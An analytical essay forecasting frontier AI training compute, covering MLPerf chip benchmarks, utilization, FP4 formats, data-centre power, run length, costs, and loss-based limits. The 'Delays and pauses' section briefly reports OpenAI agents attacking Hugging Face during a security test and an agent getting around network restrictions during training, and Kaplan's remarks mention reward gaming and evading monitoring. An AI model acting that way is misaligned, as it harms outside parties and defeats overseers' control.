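The newer chip may account for a larger share of the 1.9x gain. In the June 2026 round, both chips trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, with up-to-date software. Wccftech, a hardware news site, reported that 512 GB300s took 17.5 minutes and 512 GB200s took 27.6, a gain of 1.58x. At other cluster sizes the gain ranged from 1.4x to 1.65x. If the chip contributed that much to the 1.9x, the format and software together contributed only 1.15x to 1.35x. This is only a guide, because Llama 3.1 405B is a different kind of model, but the gain from NVFP4 on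 an unchanged GB200 was probably less than 1.5x.

Software alone can make training much faster. In June 2026, CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia chips, trained DeepSeek-V3 on 8,192 GB300s in 2.02 minutes. By November the best time on the same number of GB300s was 1.53 minutes, or 1.3 times as fast. *MLPerf Training v6.1*, an article from the German hardware site Hardwareluxx, reports that software tuning on unchanged hardware gained 20–85% for Nvidia, depending on the model, and about 20% for AMD. Comparing a new chip's result with an old chip's result from an earlier round therefore credits some of the software gain to the hardware.

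### Measured results for Rubin

Rubin made its debut in the MLPerf round of November 2026. Nvidia (2026) compared it with the GB300 in the same round, and CoreWeave compared it with its own GB200 systems:

| Test | Chips | Baseline | Measured gain | Submitted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 pretraining | 1,024 | GB300 | 1.9x | Nvidia |
| GPT-OSS-20B pretraining | 64 | GB300 | 1.6x | Nvidia |
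| Llama 3.1 8B pretraining | 72 | GB300 | 1.6x | Nvidia |
| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 72 | GB300 | 1.5x | Nvidia |
| Qwen3.5 397B RL | 64 | GB300 | 1.4x | Nvidia |
| DeepSeek-V3 pretraining | 256 | GB200 | 2.7x | CoreWeave |
| Llama 3.1 8B pretraining | 72 | GB200 | 1.9x | CoreWeave |

The first gain, from 8.03 minutes to 4.14, is 1.94x, which Nvidia rounds to 2x. Every gain is smaller than the rise in peak NVFP4 throughput, which is 2.3x over the GB300 and 3.5x over the GB200.

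Every part of a training step runs faster on Rubin, since the chip also has a higher BF16 speed than Blackwell and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth. We can extend the formula by dividing each part's share of the step by its speed-up and adding the results. If 70% of a GB200's step speeds up by 3.5x and the other 30% by 1.6x, the new step takes 0.7 ÷ 3.5 + 0.3 ÷ 1.6 = 0.39 of the old time. That is a 2.6x speed-up, close to CoreWeave's result on DeepSeek-V3.

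CoreWeave's entry is a useful check on Nvidia's, although both companies profit from a good result. CoreWeave, an Nvidia customer, trained DeepSeek-V3 on 256 Rubin chips in 17.65 minutes, within 10% of the fastest entry of that size, which took 16.12. Google, which sells chips that compete with Nvidia's, took 31.96 minutes on 256 GB300s, apparently on the same benchmark. Dividing Google's time by CoreWeave's gives a gain of 1.8x without using Nvidia's own entries.

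The gains will probably rise as the software improves. Nvidia has already repeated three of the tests with newer software and got faster times, though MLCommons, the consortium that runs MLPerf, hasn't verified the new times.

### What utilization includes

A real run is slower than these tests because it lasts far longer. The 64.6-minute test used about 550 chip-hours, while a 90-day run on 100,000 chips uses 216 million. Over weeks or months, chips and network links fail, and one failure usually stops the whole job.

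It helps to split utilization into two factors: the cluster's speed while training, as a share of peak, and the share of calendar time spent on training steps the developer keeps.

Suppose a cluster saves a checkpoint every hour, and each save stops training for one minute. Something fails twice a day, and each restart takes 15 minutes. Each failure also loses the work done since the last checkpoint, on average 30 minutes. Failures take up 90 minutes a day and checkpoints take up 24, so the cluster loses about 8% of its time. If it reaches 42% of peak while it trains, its utilization over the whole run is about 39%.

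These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how lost time grows with cluster size. With four times as many chips of the same reliability, the cluster would fail eight times a day and lose 27% of its time. Saving every 10 minutes would reduce the loss only to 21%, because the saves would take almost two and a half hours a day. A developer with a very large cluster therefore needs faster checkpoints and restarts, or software that can continue without the failed chips.

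Clusters also get less out of each chip as they grow, even when nothing fails. In Nvidia's 2025 tests on Llama 3.1 405B, going from 512 to 5,120 chips raised the speed 8.5-fold, a scaling efficiency of 85%. For DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s, training time fell from 8.03 minutes on 1,024 chips to 1.38 on 10,240, an efficiency of only 58%. Rubin's efficiency was 97% going from 256 to 1,024 chips, and Google reports 96% for its TPU v7 on up to 4,096 chips.

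This loss is probably smaller in frontier runs than in MLPerf. The MLPerf job is small and fixed, so on 10,000 chips each one has little to compute between exchanges of data. A frontier developer gives a larger cluster a larger model or more text per step, so each chip computes for longer between exchanges. But the largest MLPerf entry used about a tenth as many chips as outsiders think OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, so the tests are weak evidence about clusters of 100,000.

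### Why forecasters use 30–40%

Frontier developers rarely publish utilization, so forecasters rely on a few indirect estimates, including the 32–44% implied for GPT-4 and Epoch AI's typical range of 30–50%. The newest measurements for a large model are the MaxText tests in the table above. Utilization in FP8 was 31% and 42% before any failures, or about 29% and 39% after the 8% loss in the example.

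A figure of 30–40% is therefore reasonable for BF16 and FP8. The evidence for it is weaker than its wide use suggests, because many forecasts take it from each other and the GPT-4 estimates depend on an uncertain chip count. The figure would need adjusting for FP4.

### Why utilization falls as peak throughput rises

When a new format raises the peak by a factor of *s*, utilization is multiplied by the speed-up divided by *s*. In the example with *f* = 0.7, a run at 40% utilization in FP8 would become 1.54x as fast if the peak doubled, and its utilization would fall to 31%. If the peak tripled, as it does on the GB300, the run would become 1.88x as fast and its utilization would fall to 25%.

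Newer chips have the same problem even without a change of format. Rubin's FP8 peak is 3.5 times Blackwell's, but its memory bandwidth is only 2.4 times as high, so its arithmetic units spend more of their time waiting for data.

To see how much this matters, consider 10,000 packages running for 90 days. The table compares the FLOP they would deliver at a flat 40% utilization with the FLOP at the speeds Nvidia measured for Llama 3.1 405B, less 8% for failures and checkpoints:

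| Chip and format | Total at 40% utilization | Total at measured speed | Utilization implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, FP8 | 1.6e26 | 1.1e26 | 29% |
| GB200, NVFP4 | 3.1e26 | 1.6e26 | 21% |
| GB300, FP8 | 1.6e26 | 1.5e26 | 39% |
| GB300, NVFP4 | 4.7e26 | 2.6e26 | 22% |
| Rubin, NVFP4 (estimated) | 1.1e27 | 4.2e26 to 4.9e26 | 15–18% |

Nobody has published the equivalent speed for Rubin, so the last row multiplies the GB300's speed by 1.6 to 1.9, the range of Rubin's gains in pretraining. The speeds count raw FLOP, and some operations in the NVFP4 rows use wider formats. An estimate that assumes 40% utilization in FP4 is too high by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.6.

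For NVFP4 runs, 20% is a better central assumption, with a range of 15–30%. The upper end allows for developers who tune their software more thoroughly than public libraries are tuned. The gains between MLPerf rounds suggest that this tuning could make a large difference. The lower end allows for the problems of mixture-of-experts models, which the Llama tests don't include.

### Mixture-of-experts models and memory

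Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently than dense ones. One layer's experts are spread over the chips of a rack or more, so each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. All the chips send at once, and when many tokens are routed to the same expert, its chip receives a burst of traffic that can delay the other chips.

For the June 2026 round, Nvidia tackled several causes of delay in DeepSeek-V3's training and published the gain from most of them:

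| Cause of delay | Remedy | Gain in whole-run speed |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU waits for the CPU to handle work whose size depends on the tokens | Run the whole step on the GPU and merge small operations | Over 8% |
| Tokens move between chips | Overlap one batch's traffic with another batch's arithmetic | 8% |
| Choosing experts and rearranging tokens takes time | Merge the operations and use FP32 instead of FP64 | 5% |
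| Some groups of chips finish their layers before others | Divide the layers more evenly | 4% |

If the gains multiply, they combine to about 27%, and hardly any of that came from faster matrix multiplication. The same CPU fix made the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B 93% faster, so about half of its earlier step time was avoidable delay.

Memory requirements add to the communication by spreading the model over more chips. The master weights and optimizer averages for a dense model with a trillion parameters take 12 terabytes, which fit on 42 GB300 packages. Inactive parameters need the same storage as active ones, so a model with a trillion active parameters out of 8 trillion needs 96 terabytes, or at least 333 packages, though it uses the same number of FLOP per token. That is more than four racks, not counting memory for the activations stored for the backward pass.

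Data moves more slowly between packages than between a chip and its own memory. A Rubin package reads its memory at 19.2 terabytes per second but exchanges data with the rest of its rack at 3.6 terabytes per second. The links between racks in Nvidia's 2025 entry ran at 800 gigabits, or 0.1 terabytes, per second. Larger memory therefore raises utilization by reducing this traffic, even though it adds no arithmetic speed. For example, the GB300's extra memory let Nvidia fit all of Llama 2 70B on one chip for a light fine-tuning test, which eliminated communication between chips.

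### The cost of generating text in RL

During RL the model also generates its attempts one token at a time. For each new token, the chip reads much of the model and the stored record of the text so far but does little arithmetic with them, so generation usually runs at a far lower share of peak speed than pretraining does.

Suppose a chip reaches 35% of peak on the passes that score the attempts and learn from them, but only 10% on generation. In GRPO, generation uses 2 of every 10 FLOP, so it would take almost as long as the other passes combined, and overall utilization would be 23%. If generation ran at 5% of peak, overall utilization would fall to 16%.

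The MLPerf results also suggest that RL gains less from better hardware. Rubin's 1.4x gain over the GB300 in RL is the smallest in the table above. On the same RL test, CoreWeave took 22.78 minutes with 256 GB200s, and Nvidia took 10.44 minutes with 1,024 Rubin chips. Nvidia finished only 2.2 times as fast with 4 times as many chips, each with 3.5 times the peak performance. Hardwareluxx also found that adding chips helped far less in this test than in pretraining, and suspects the cause is limits in how the work can be divided.

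Google reports that in its own RL entry, on 640 TPUs, the training chips waited less than 3% of the time. That is a good result for those chips, but it doesn't show how busy the chips that generated the attempts were.

A test by Epoch AI gives another reason for caution about generation speed. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, an article on the Russian site iXBT, Epoch AI checked the index by running the Kimi K3 model on GB300s and got about half the calculated throughput. The index ignores how mature the software is, which may explain much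 of the gap.

The test covered one model and one chip, and it measured serving, not training. But it shows that even a calculation that includes memory and communication can be off by a factor of two, so a forecaster should allow at least that much error when estimating the time RL spends generating text.

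## Estimating the chips, time and money one run will get

To estimate the size of a run from a chip's measured speed, we also need to know how many chips the developer will use and for how long. Buildings and electricity limit the number of chips. Within that limit, the developer decides how to divide them among the run, customers, experiments and other models.

### The largest sites

Data centres are hard to hide, so outsiders know more about them than about training runs. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates how much power each site can supply to its computing equipment, excluding cooling. Where Epoch AI knows the number and type of chips, it multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip. Elsewhere it often infers the power from visible cooling equipment, which is less reliable. About 80% of its estimates fall within a factor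 of 1.4 of the true value.

The table combines these figures with Epoch AI's estimates of each site's capacity in H100-equivalents. Those for dates after May 2026 are projections.

| Site | Users | Power, November 2026 | Planned power | H100-equivalents, late 2026 | H100-equivalents, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW (2028) | 820,000 | 1.7 million (March 2028) |
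| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 946 MW | 1,531 MW (2027) | 1.1 million | – |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | OpenAI | 824 MW | – | 1.0 million | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | OpenAI, Microsoft | – | 2,263 MW (2028) | 450,000 | 890,000 (February 2027) |
| Stargate New Mexico (Oracle) | OpenAI | – | 1,750 MW (2028) | none | – |
| Hyperion (Meta) | Meta | – | 1,632 MW (2028) | none | 3.7 million (January 2028) |

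SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI. New Carlisle runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, while Colossus 2 and Abilene run on Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well for Abilene, which has about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,300 per megawatt for a GB200 rack at 140 kilowatts.

Hyperion's planned 3.7 million H100-equivalents work out at about 2,300 per megawatt. If Meta fills the site with Nvidia's Rubin chips, it could reach that figure in FP8 but not in BF16, where a Rubin rack provides only about 1,300 per megawatt. Epoch AI is therefore probably counting 8-bit speed for such sites. If so, multiplying 3.7 million by the H100's BF16 speed would overstate Hyperion's BF16 capacity by about 75%.

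The record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3x a year. The largest training runs grew faster over the long run, at 4.6x a year.

Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of three Amazon sites, Fluidstack's Lake Mariner (shared with the Emirati company G42) and both Colossus sites. Without Colossus 2, which Anthropic shares with two other companies, these sites add up to about 2 million H100-equivalents by the end of October 2026, with about 40% of that at New Carlisle. Epoch AI names no users for Google's own sites, so the total excludes any capacity Anthropic rents there. A run of 1e26 FLOP in BF16, which takes about 32,500 H100s for 90 days, would need less than 2% of the 2 million.

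To see what larger runs need, we can divide 1e27 FLOP by the work that one chip package does in 90 days. The table uses the utilization that Nvidia's tests imply and outside estimates of rack power:

| Chip and format | Packages for 1e27 FLOP | Power for 1e27 FLOP | Power for 1e28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, FP8 | 89,000 | 170 MW | 1,700 MW |
| GB200, NVFP4 | 61,000 | 120 MW | 1,200 MW |
| GB300, NVFP4 | 39,000 | 83 MW | 830 MW |
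| Rubin, NVFP4 (estimated) | 22,000 | 69 MW | 690 MW |

A run of 1e27 FLOP fits easily into any of the three largest sites. A 90-day run of 1e28 FLOP on GB200s doesn't fit into any of them. On GB300s in NVFP4 it would take almost 90% of Colossus 2, and on Rubin it would take less than a third of Fairwater Wisconsin's planned power. The machines for a 1e28 run will therefore probably exist by 2028, but Epoch AI points out that a site can run many jobs at once or serve several customers.

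### Whether one run can span several sites

A developer could combine sites to exceed the limit of any one site. Even a single site may not work as one machine, because Epoch AI groups buildings that are usually less than about 10 kilometres apart and says they may or may not share a network.

In the simplest arrangement, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains on different text. At the end of each step, the sites exchange gradients, add them up and make the same update. A mixture-of-experts model with 8 trillion total parameters, 1 trillion of them active, has 16 terabytes of gradients in BF16. If a run covers 170 trillion tokens in 90 days, with 50 million tokens in each step, it takes 3.4 million steps, or one every 2.3 seconds. Each site then has to send about 7 terabytes (56 terabits) per second.

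A long-distance optical fibre carries tens of terabits per second, so a few fibres could handle this traffic between two sites if the chips keep working while the gradients travel. If the chips had to wait for the gradients, limiting the wait to a tenth of each step would require ten times the capacity. Distance adds little delay, since a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre.

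RL is easier to split across sites. One site can generate the model's attempts and send them as text, which is tiny compared with gradients. It also receives updated weights from time to time.

The harder problem may be that the sites use different chips. In a video that Anthropic showed to investors before it listed its shares, co-founder Tom Brown says that Anthropic trains and serves Claude on Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips (transcribed in Willison, 2026). This doesn't mean that one run used all four. Amazon's Trainium3, for example, gets no extra peak speed from four-bit numbers, so a run that mixed it with Nvidia's chips would have to divide the work unevenly or leave some chips idle. A reasonable forecast assumes that one site does the pretraining, with a run across several sites possible but less likely.

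### How long a run should last

Frontier runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI fitted a trend to 38 large language models released since 2020 and found that training time grew about 1.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. It attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs.

This growth should stop at some point, because a long run ties the developer to old chips and old methods. Suppose a developer wants a model by a fixed date. A run lasting *L* years has to start *L* years earlier, with the chips and algorithms available then. If these improve together by a factor of e^*g* a year, the run achieves, up to a constant:

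**effective compute = L × e^(−gL)**

The first factor rises as the run gets longer, and the second falls because the technology is older. Their product is highest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI's median estimates are that algorithms improve by 3x a year and the computation a dollar buys by 1.35x. Together they improve by 4.05x a year, so *g* is 1.4 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's median for the longest worthwhile run, which has a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The trend in training time reaches that length in May 2027, but could do so anywhere between August 2025 and September 2029.

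The formula also shows how soft this limit is:

| Length of run | Effective compute, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |

Extending a run from three months to six raises its effective compute by about 40%, but extending it from six to almost nine adds only 6%. Few developers would give up months of sales for a gain that small. The best run length is also shorter when algorithms improve faster. At 6x a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, it would be about 5.7 months.

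Epoch AI's model assumes that progress is smooth. It also allows a developer to add new chips during a run, which weakens the case for waiting until more of them arrive. Better hardware is still a reason to wait, because money spent on today's chips can't be spent on next year's.

The trend implies that a typical frontier run lasted about seven and a half months at the end of 2026, but most outside estimates assume about 90 days. The same chips would do 2.5 times as much work in the longer period. I would not rely fully on the trend, because it includes only models whose training time someone has estimated, and developers have disclosed less in recent years. Three to six months is a reasonable range.

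### What a run costs

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic's spending is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. These totals include the cost of serving customers.

Chip rental prices give a rough cost for one run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for an H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market and which has the same peak speed as the H100. If newer chips rent in proportion to their BF16 speed, 1e27 FLOP would cost $0.7–1.5 billion on GB200s in FP8, $0.5–1.0 billion on GB200s in NVFP4, and $0.3–0.6 billion on GB300s in NVFP4. A run of 1e28 FLOP would cost ten times as much.

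Anthropic could therefore pay for a 1e27 run with 3–15% of one quarter's compute spending. A 1e28 run would take 30–60% of that spending on GB300s, or 70–150% on GB200s in FP8.

### The share that goes to one model

Denain and Wu looked at what share of a company's research and development (R&D) compute goes into the final training runs of its released models. For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in January 2026. For these two, Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each released model's final run by dividing its training FLOP by the useful FLOP a chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the hourly price of a chip. They compared the total with R&D compute spending one quarter earlier, since a company pays for a model before releasing it.

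| Company and period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. One model can take a large part of the compute for final runs. Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo 02, took about 40% of the company's training compute, and that without the Hailuo models its share for final runs falls to about 12%.

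The estimates are rough. The article assumes 5–20% utilization for RL in one place and 1–10% in another, and the choice can change the estimated cost of RL severalfold. The shares are also of spending, and final runs usually keep their chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the FLOP is probably higher.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how it divides its compute between R&D and customers. If half went to R&D and 10% of that to final runs, all the final runs of the third quarter would have cost about $500 million, roughly the price of one 1e27 run in NVFP4. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP is consistent with this estimate, because it released several models that quarter and a 1e26 run in BF16 costs only about $100–200 million.

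At the same 5% of total spending, a 1e28 run on GB300s would require a company to spend $60–120 billion a quarter. Anthropic would reach that level between late 2027 and the middle of 2028 if its spending kept growing by 4x a year, which is a strong assumption. It could do the run sooner by giving it a larger share of spending.

The supply of chips wouldn't necessarily prevent a run of this size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

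### The case for a larger pretraining run

OpenAI has made the strongest public argument for better pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the various methods used to build AI systems mostly draw on abilities a model already gained by learning to predict text. He tracks this learning with log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. It is the average of −ln(p) over tokens of text the model hasn't seen, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−0.91), or about 40%.

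Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that OpenAI associates with different losses. The probabilities assume that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual:

| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 could usefully reason in written steps |
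| 0.76 | 47% | A later model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | OpenAI expects further new abilities but doesn't know which |

If Pachocki is right, a developer that stops improving its pretraining will miss abilities its rivals get. But the list doesn't show that lower loss caused each new ability, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi. OpenAI's RL and data also improved over the same years. Mowshowitz notes too that OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in that period came from later stages of training. The loss has fallen sharply since GPT-5.3.

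### What else the compute could do

A 1e28 run uses as much compute as a hundred runs of 1e26, so a developer has to weigh it against other uses of those chips.

OpenAI scaled up RL on a smaller model for GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI had little time and was under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic in coding. Scaling up RL takes many experiments and a lot of high-quality tasks, and both are harder to arrange for a larger and newer model. Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more.

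**Cheaper models to serve.** At the best ratio of tokens to parameters, a model pretrained with 1e28 FLOP would have about ten times as many active parameters as one pretrained with 1e26, and would need about ten times as much arithmetic to generate each token. In late 2024, both OpenAI and Anthropic had larger models that they hadn't released. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* doubted that cost was the reason, because OpenAI had just started charging $200 a month for its best model, and concluded that the larger models weren't much better. That argument is weaker for 2026, since Anthropic now sells Mythos and Fable, which are larger than its Opus models. A developer can also keep a very large model in-house and use it to train smaller ones.

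At the usual ratios of tokens to parameters, a pretraining run of 1e28 FLOP would repeat a text dataset the size of recent ones 6 to 16 times, more than the five repetitions that worked well in small experiments. If the developer stopped at five, it could spend the remaining FLOP on a larger model with about 8 trillion active parameters, but that model would be even more expensive to serve. Putting half the compute into RL, or adding images, video and synthetic text, would reduce the need to repeat text.

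**Better algorithms.** In the investor video, Brown describes "compute multipliers". A multiplier of 4 lets Anthropic train the same model with a quarter of the compute, and successive multipliers compound. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) describes a slide from the presentation showing Anthropic's pretraining multiplier rising from July 2024 to October 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, thinks the curve shows progress speeding up. He says the company could already retrain Mythos with a fraction of the original compute.

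The slide is weak evidence because its vertical axis has no numbers. According to a footnote, the positions of the points are based on internal approximations and are only illustrative. Omar Khattab of MIT thinks this leaves the chart without content, while a former Anthropic employee called the footnote standard legal language. The slide's origin has not been independently confirmed. The offering documents mention a gain of more than 4x in "compute efficiency", but that figure measures revenue per unit of compute, not training efficiency.

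### Could a developer stay below 1e26?

According to IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that better algorithms produced much of the recent gain in capability, and that progress may speed up even if training runs don't grow much. If so, a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 1e26 FLOP on one run. OpenAI's loss trend offers a way to test this, because it shows how far compute alone could have taken a model.

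GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and GPT-4.5 had 0.876, a fall of 3.7%. GPT-4.5 took between 3 and 15 times as much compute, depending on whether we use the estimate from benchmark scores or the one from hardware. The model that did well in mathematics had a loss of 0.76, a further fall of 13%, or 3.7 steps of the same size. If each step still took 3 times as much compute, that model would have needed about 60 times as much as GPT-4.5, or roughly 4e27 FLOP. At 15 times per step, it would have needed more than 20,000 times as much, which is impossible.

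So most of the improvement probably came from better algorithms and data, which fits McCandlish's account. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI credits the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. The article doesn't give each factor's share.

The calculation has a serious weakness. GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 used different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, and loss per token depends on the split. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one tokenizer divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, the second model's loss per token is 11% higher because the same total loss is divided among fewer tokens. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. If the change made the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 look half as large as it was, the low estimate falls from 60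 times GPT-4.5's compute to about 8 times, or 5e26 FLOP, which OpenAI could easily have afforded. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on a small amount of text.

Even if McCandlish is right about the past, whether a developer can stay below 1e26 depends on its competitors, because better algorithms strengthen large runs as well as small ones. To match a rival that trains with 1e27 FLOP, a developer that stays at 1e26 needs algorithms ten times as efficient as the rival's. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, Epoch AI's median, that is a lead of about two years. Anthropic may believe that it has a lead, but it can't see its rivals' training data, as IT之家 reports. A cap of 1e26 looks sustainable if a company has a large algorithmic lead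 or the industry agrees to the cap, and unlikely otherwise.

Anthropic's plans don't suggest that it has stopped caring about pretraining. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's internal model from November 2026 has a much lower loss than earlier ones and scores much higher than Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's combined benchmark index. Anthropic hasn't said how much compute this model took.

### Pretraining loss as a limit

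Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Such limits would capture improvements from better algorithms, which a FLOP threshold misses. They also wouldn't depend on number formats, since the number of bits used per operation affects a model's loss only if it damages quality.

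Microsoft's MAI-2 Base has a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The comparison is fair because Microsoft used the same tokenizer and OpenAI allowed it to use the text. Comparing other companies' models would require a shared test set and a measure that removes the effect of the tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggests that these companies report bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the raw text.

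Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis, on its own, for a limit. His main objection is that RL can make a model much more capable without changing its loss, so a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. According to IT之家, he adds that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone could push them towards more RL, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He would combine benchmarks of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and auditors working inside the companies.

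A limit on loss would make hardware a weaker predictor of the size of a run. A developer close to the limit would have little reason to use 1e28 FLOP for pretraining, but could still use it for RL.

### Delays and pauses

Safety concerns have already delayed at least one run. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would begin pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of six weeks or more. According to Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, his reasons were better protection against theft of the model's weights and better alignment work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, and it wants Congress to require all frontier labs to wait 60 to 90 days.

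Nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also says in the prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", so investors shouldn't read it as a promise of further delays.

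If pretraining starts in January and lasts three to six months, it will end between April and July 2027, with much of the RL still to come. The six-week delay doesn't make the run smaller. The largest sites are doubling in capacity every seven months, so waiting could give Anthropic about 15% more computing power.

OpenAI's pauses affected training more directly. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused RL training for two weeks on models meant for release, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent got around network restrictions during another training run, and OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Its published losses include an unreleased model from November,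 so either pretraining had resumed by then or that model had finished pretraining before the pause.

If RL pauses for two weeks and OpenAI keeps its release date, a three-month RL stage loses about 15% of its compute. If OpenAI delays the release by two weeks instead, the total compute stays the same.

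## Working out a forecast and its range of error

Suppose a developer has 1 gigawatt of power for its racks, not counting cooling, and uses all of it for one training run for 100 days. That is enough for 7,143 GB200 racks at 140 kilowatts each, or about 514,000 packages. Each package peaks at 2.5 petaFLOP/s in BF16, so the site peaks at 1.29e21 FLOP/s. At 35% utilization it delivers 4.5e20 useful FLOP/s. Over the run's 8.64 million seconds, the total is 3.9e27 FLOP.

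The table repeats the calculation for the other formats and for two newer chips, keeping utilization at 35%:

| Chip | Rack power | Packages per gigawatt | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 140 kW | 514,000 | 3.9e27 | 7.8e27 | 1.6e28 |
| GB300 | 154 kW | 468,000 | 3.5e27 | 7.1e27 | 2.1e28 |
| Rubin | 225 kW | 320,000 | 3.9e27 | 1.7e28 | 3.4e28 |

The rack powers are outside estimates. Nesov sometimes assumes up to 180 kilowatts for a Blackwell rack and another 10% for networking, which gives 365,000 to 465,000 packages per gigawatt. By those figures, the GB200 row is roughly 10–40% too high.

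### What a gigawatt of Rubin adds

A gigawatt of Rubin does no more work in BF16 than a gigawatt of GB200s, as the speeds per watt implied. Rubin's whole 2.2x gain comes from FP8 and FP4.

A forecaster who assumes that each new chip generation does more work per watt will therefore overestimate the size of any run that stays in BF16. The gain from FP8 is safer to assume than the gain from FP4. DeepSeek trained a strong model in FP8 in 2024, and a commenter on Nesov's essay *What o3 Becomes by 2028* quoted a claim by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that most frontier labs already used it. If four-bit training works poorly at large scale, a developer with Rubin chips would lose only the last doubling in the table.

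### Correcting the FP4 figures

The FP4 column needs two corrections. Utilization in NVFP4 is about 21% on the GB200, 22% on the GB300 and an estimated 15–18% on Rubin, based on the speeds Nvidia measured, less 8% for failures and checkpoints.

Dividing the corrected total by 1.25, the central guess for the loss penalty, then gives the FLOP needed to get the same result in a wider format.

| 1 gigawatt for 100 days | FP8, measured speed | FP4, 35% utilization | FP4, measured speed | FP4, after the loss penalty |
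|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 6.4e27 | 1.6e28 | 9.3e27 | 7.5e27 |
| GB300 | 7.9e27 | 2.1e28 | 1.3e28 | 1.1e28 |
| Rubin | 1.1e28 (inferred) | 3.4e28 | 1.6e28 (estimated) | 1.3e28 |

Between 38% and 50% of the FP4 total remains after both corrections. Nobody has published a comparable FP8 speed for Rubin, so the figure in the table assumes that switching from FP8 to FP4 speeds up Rubin by 1.44x, as it does the GB200, because the switch doubles the peak speed of both chips.

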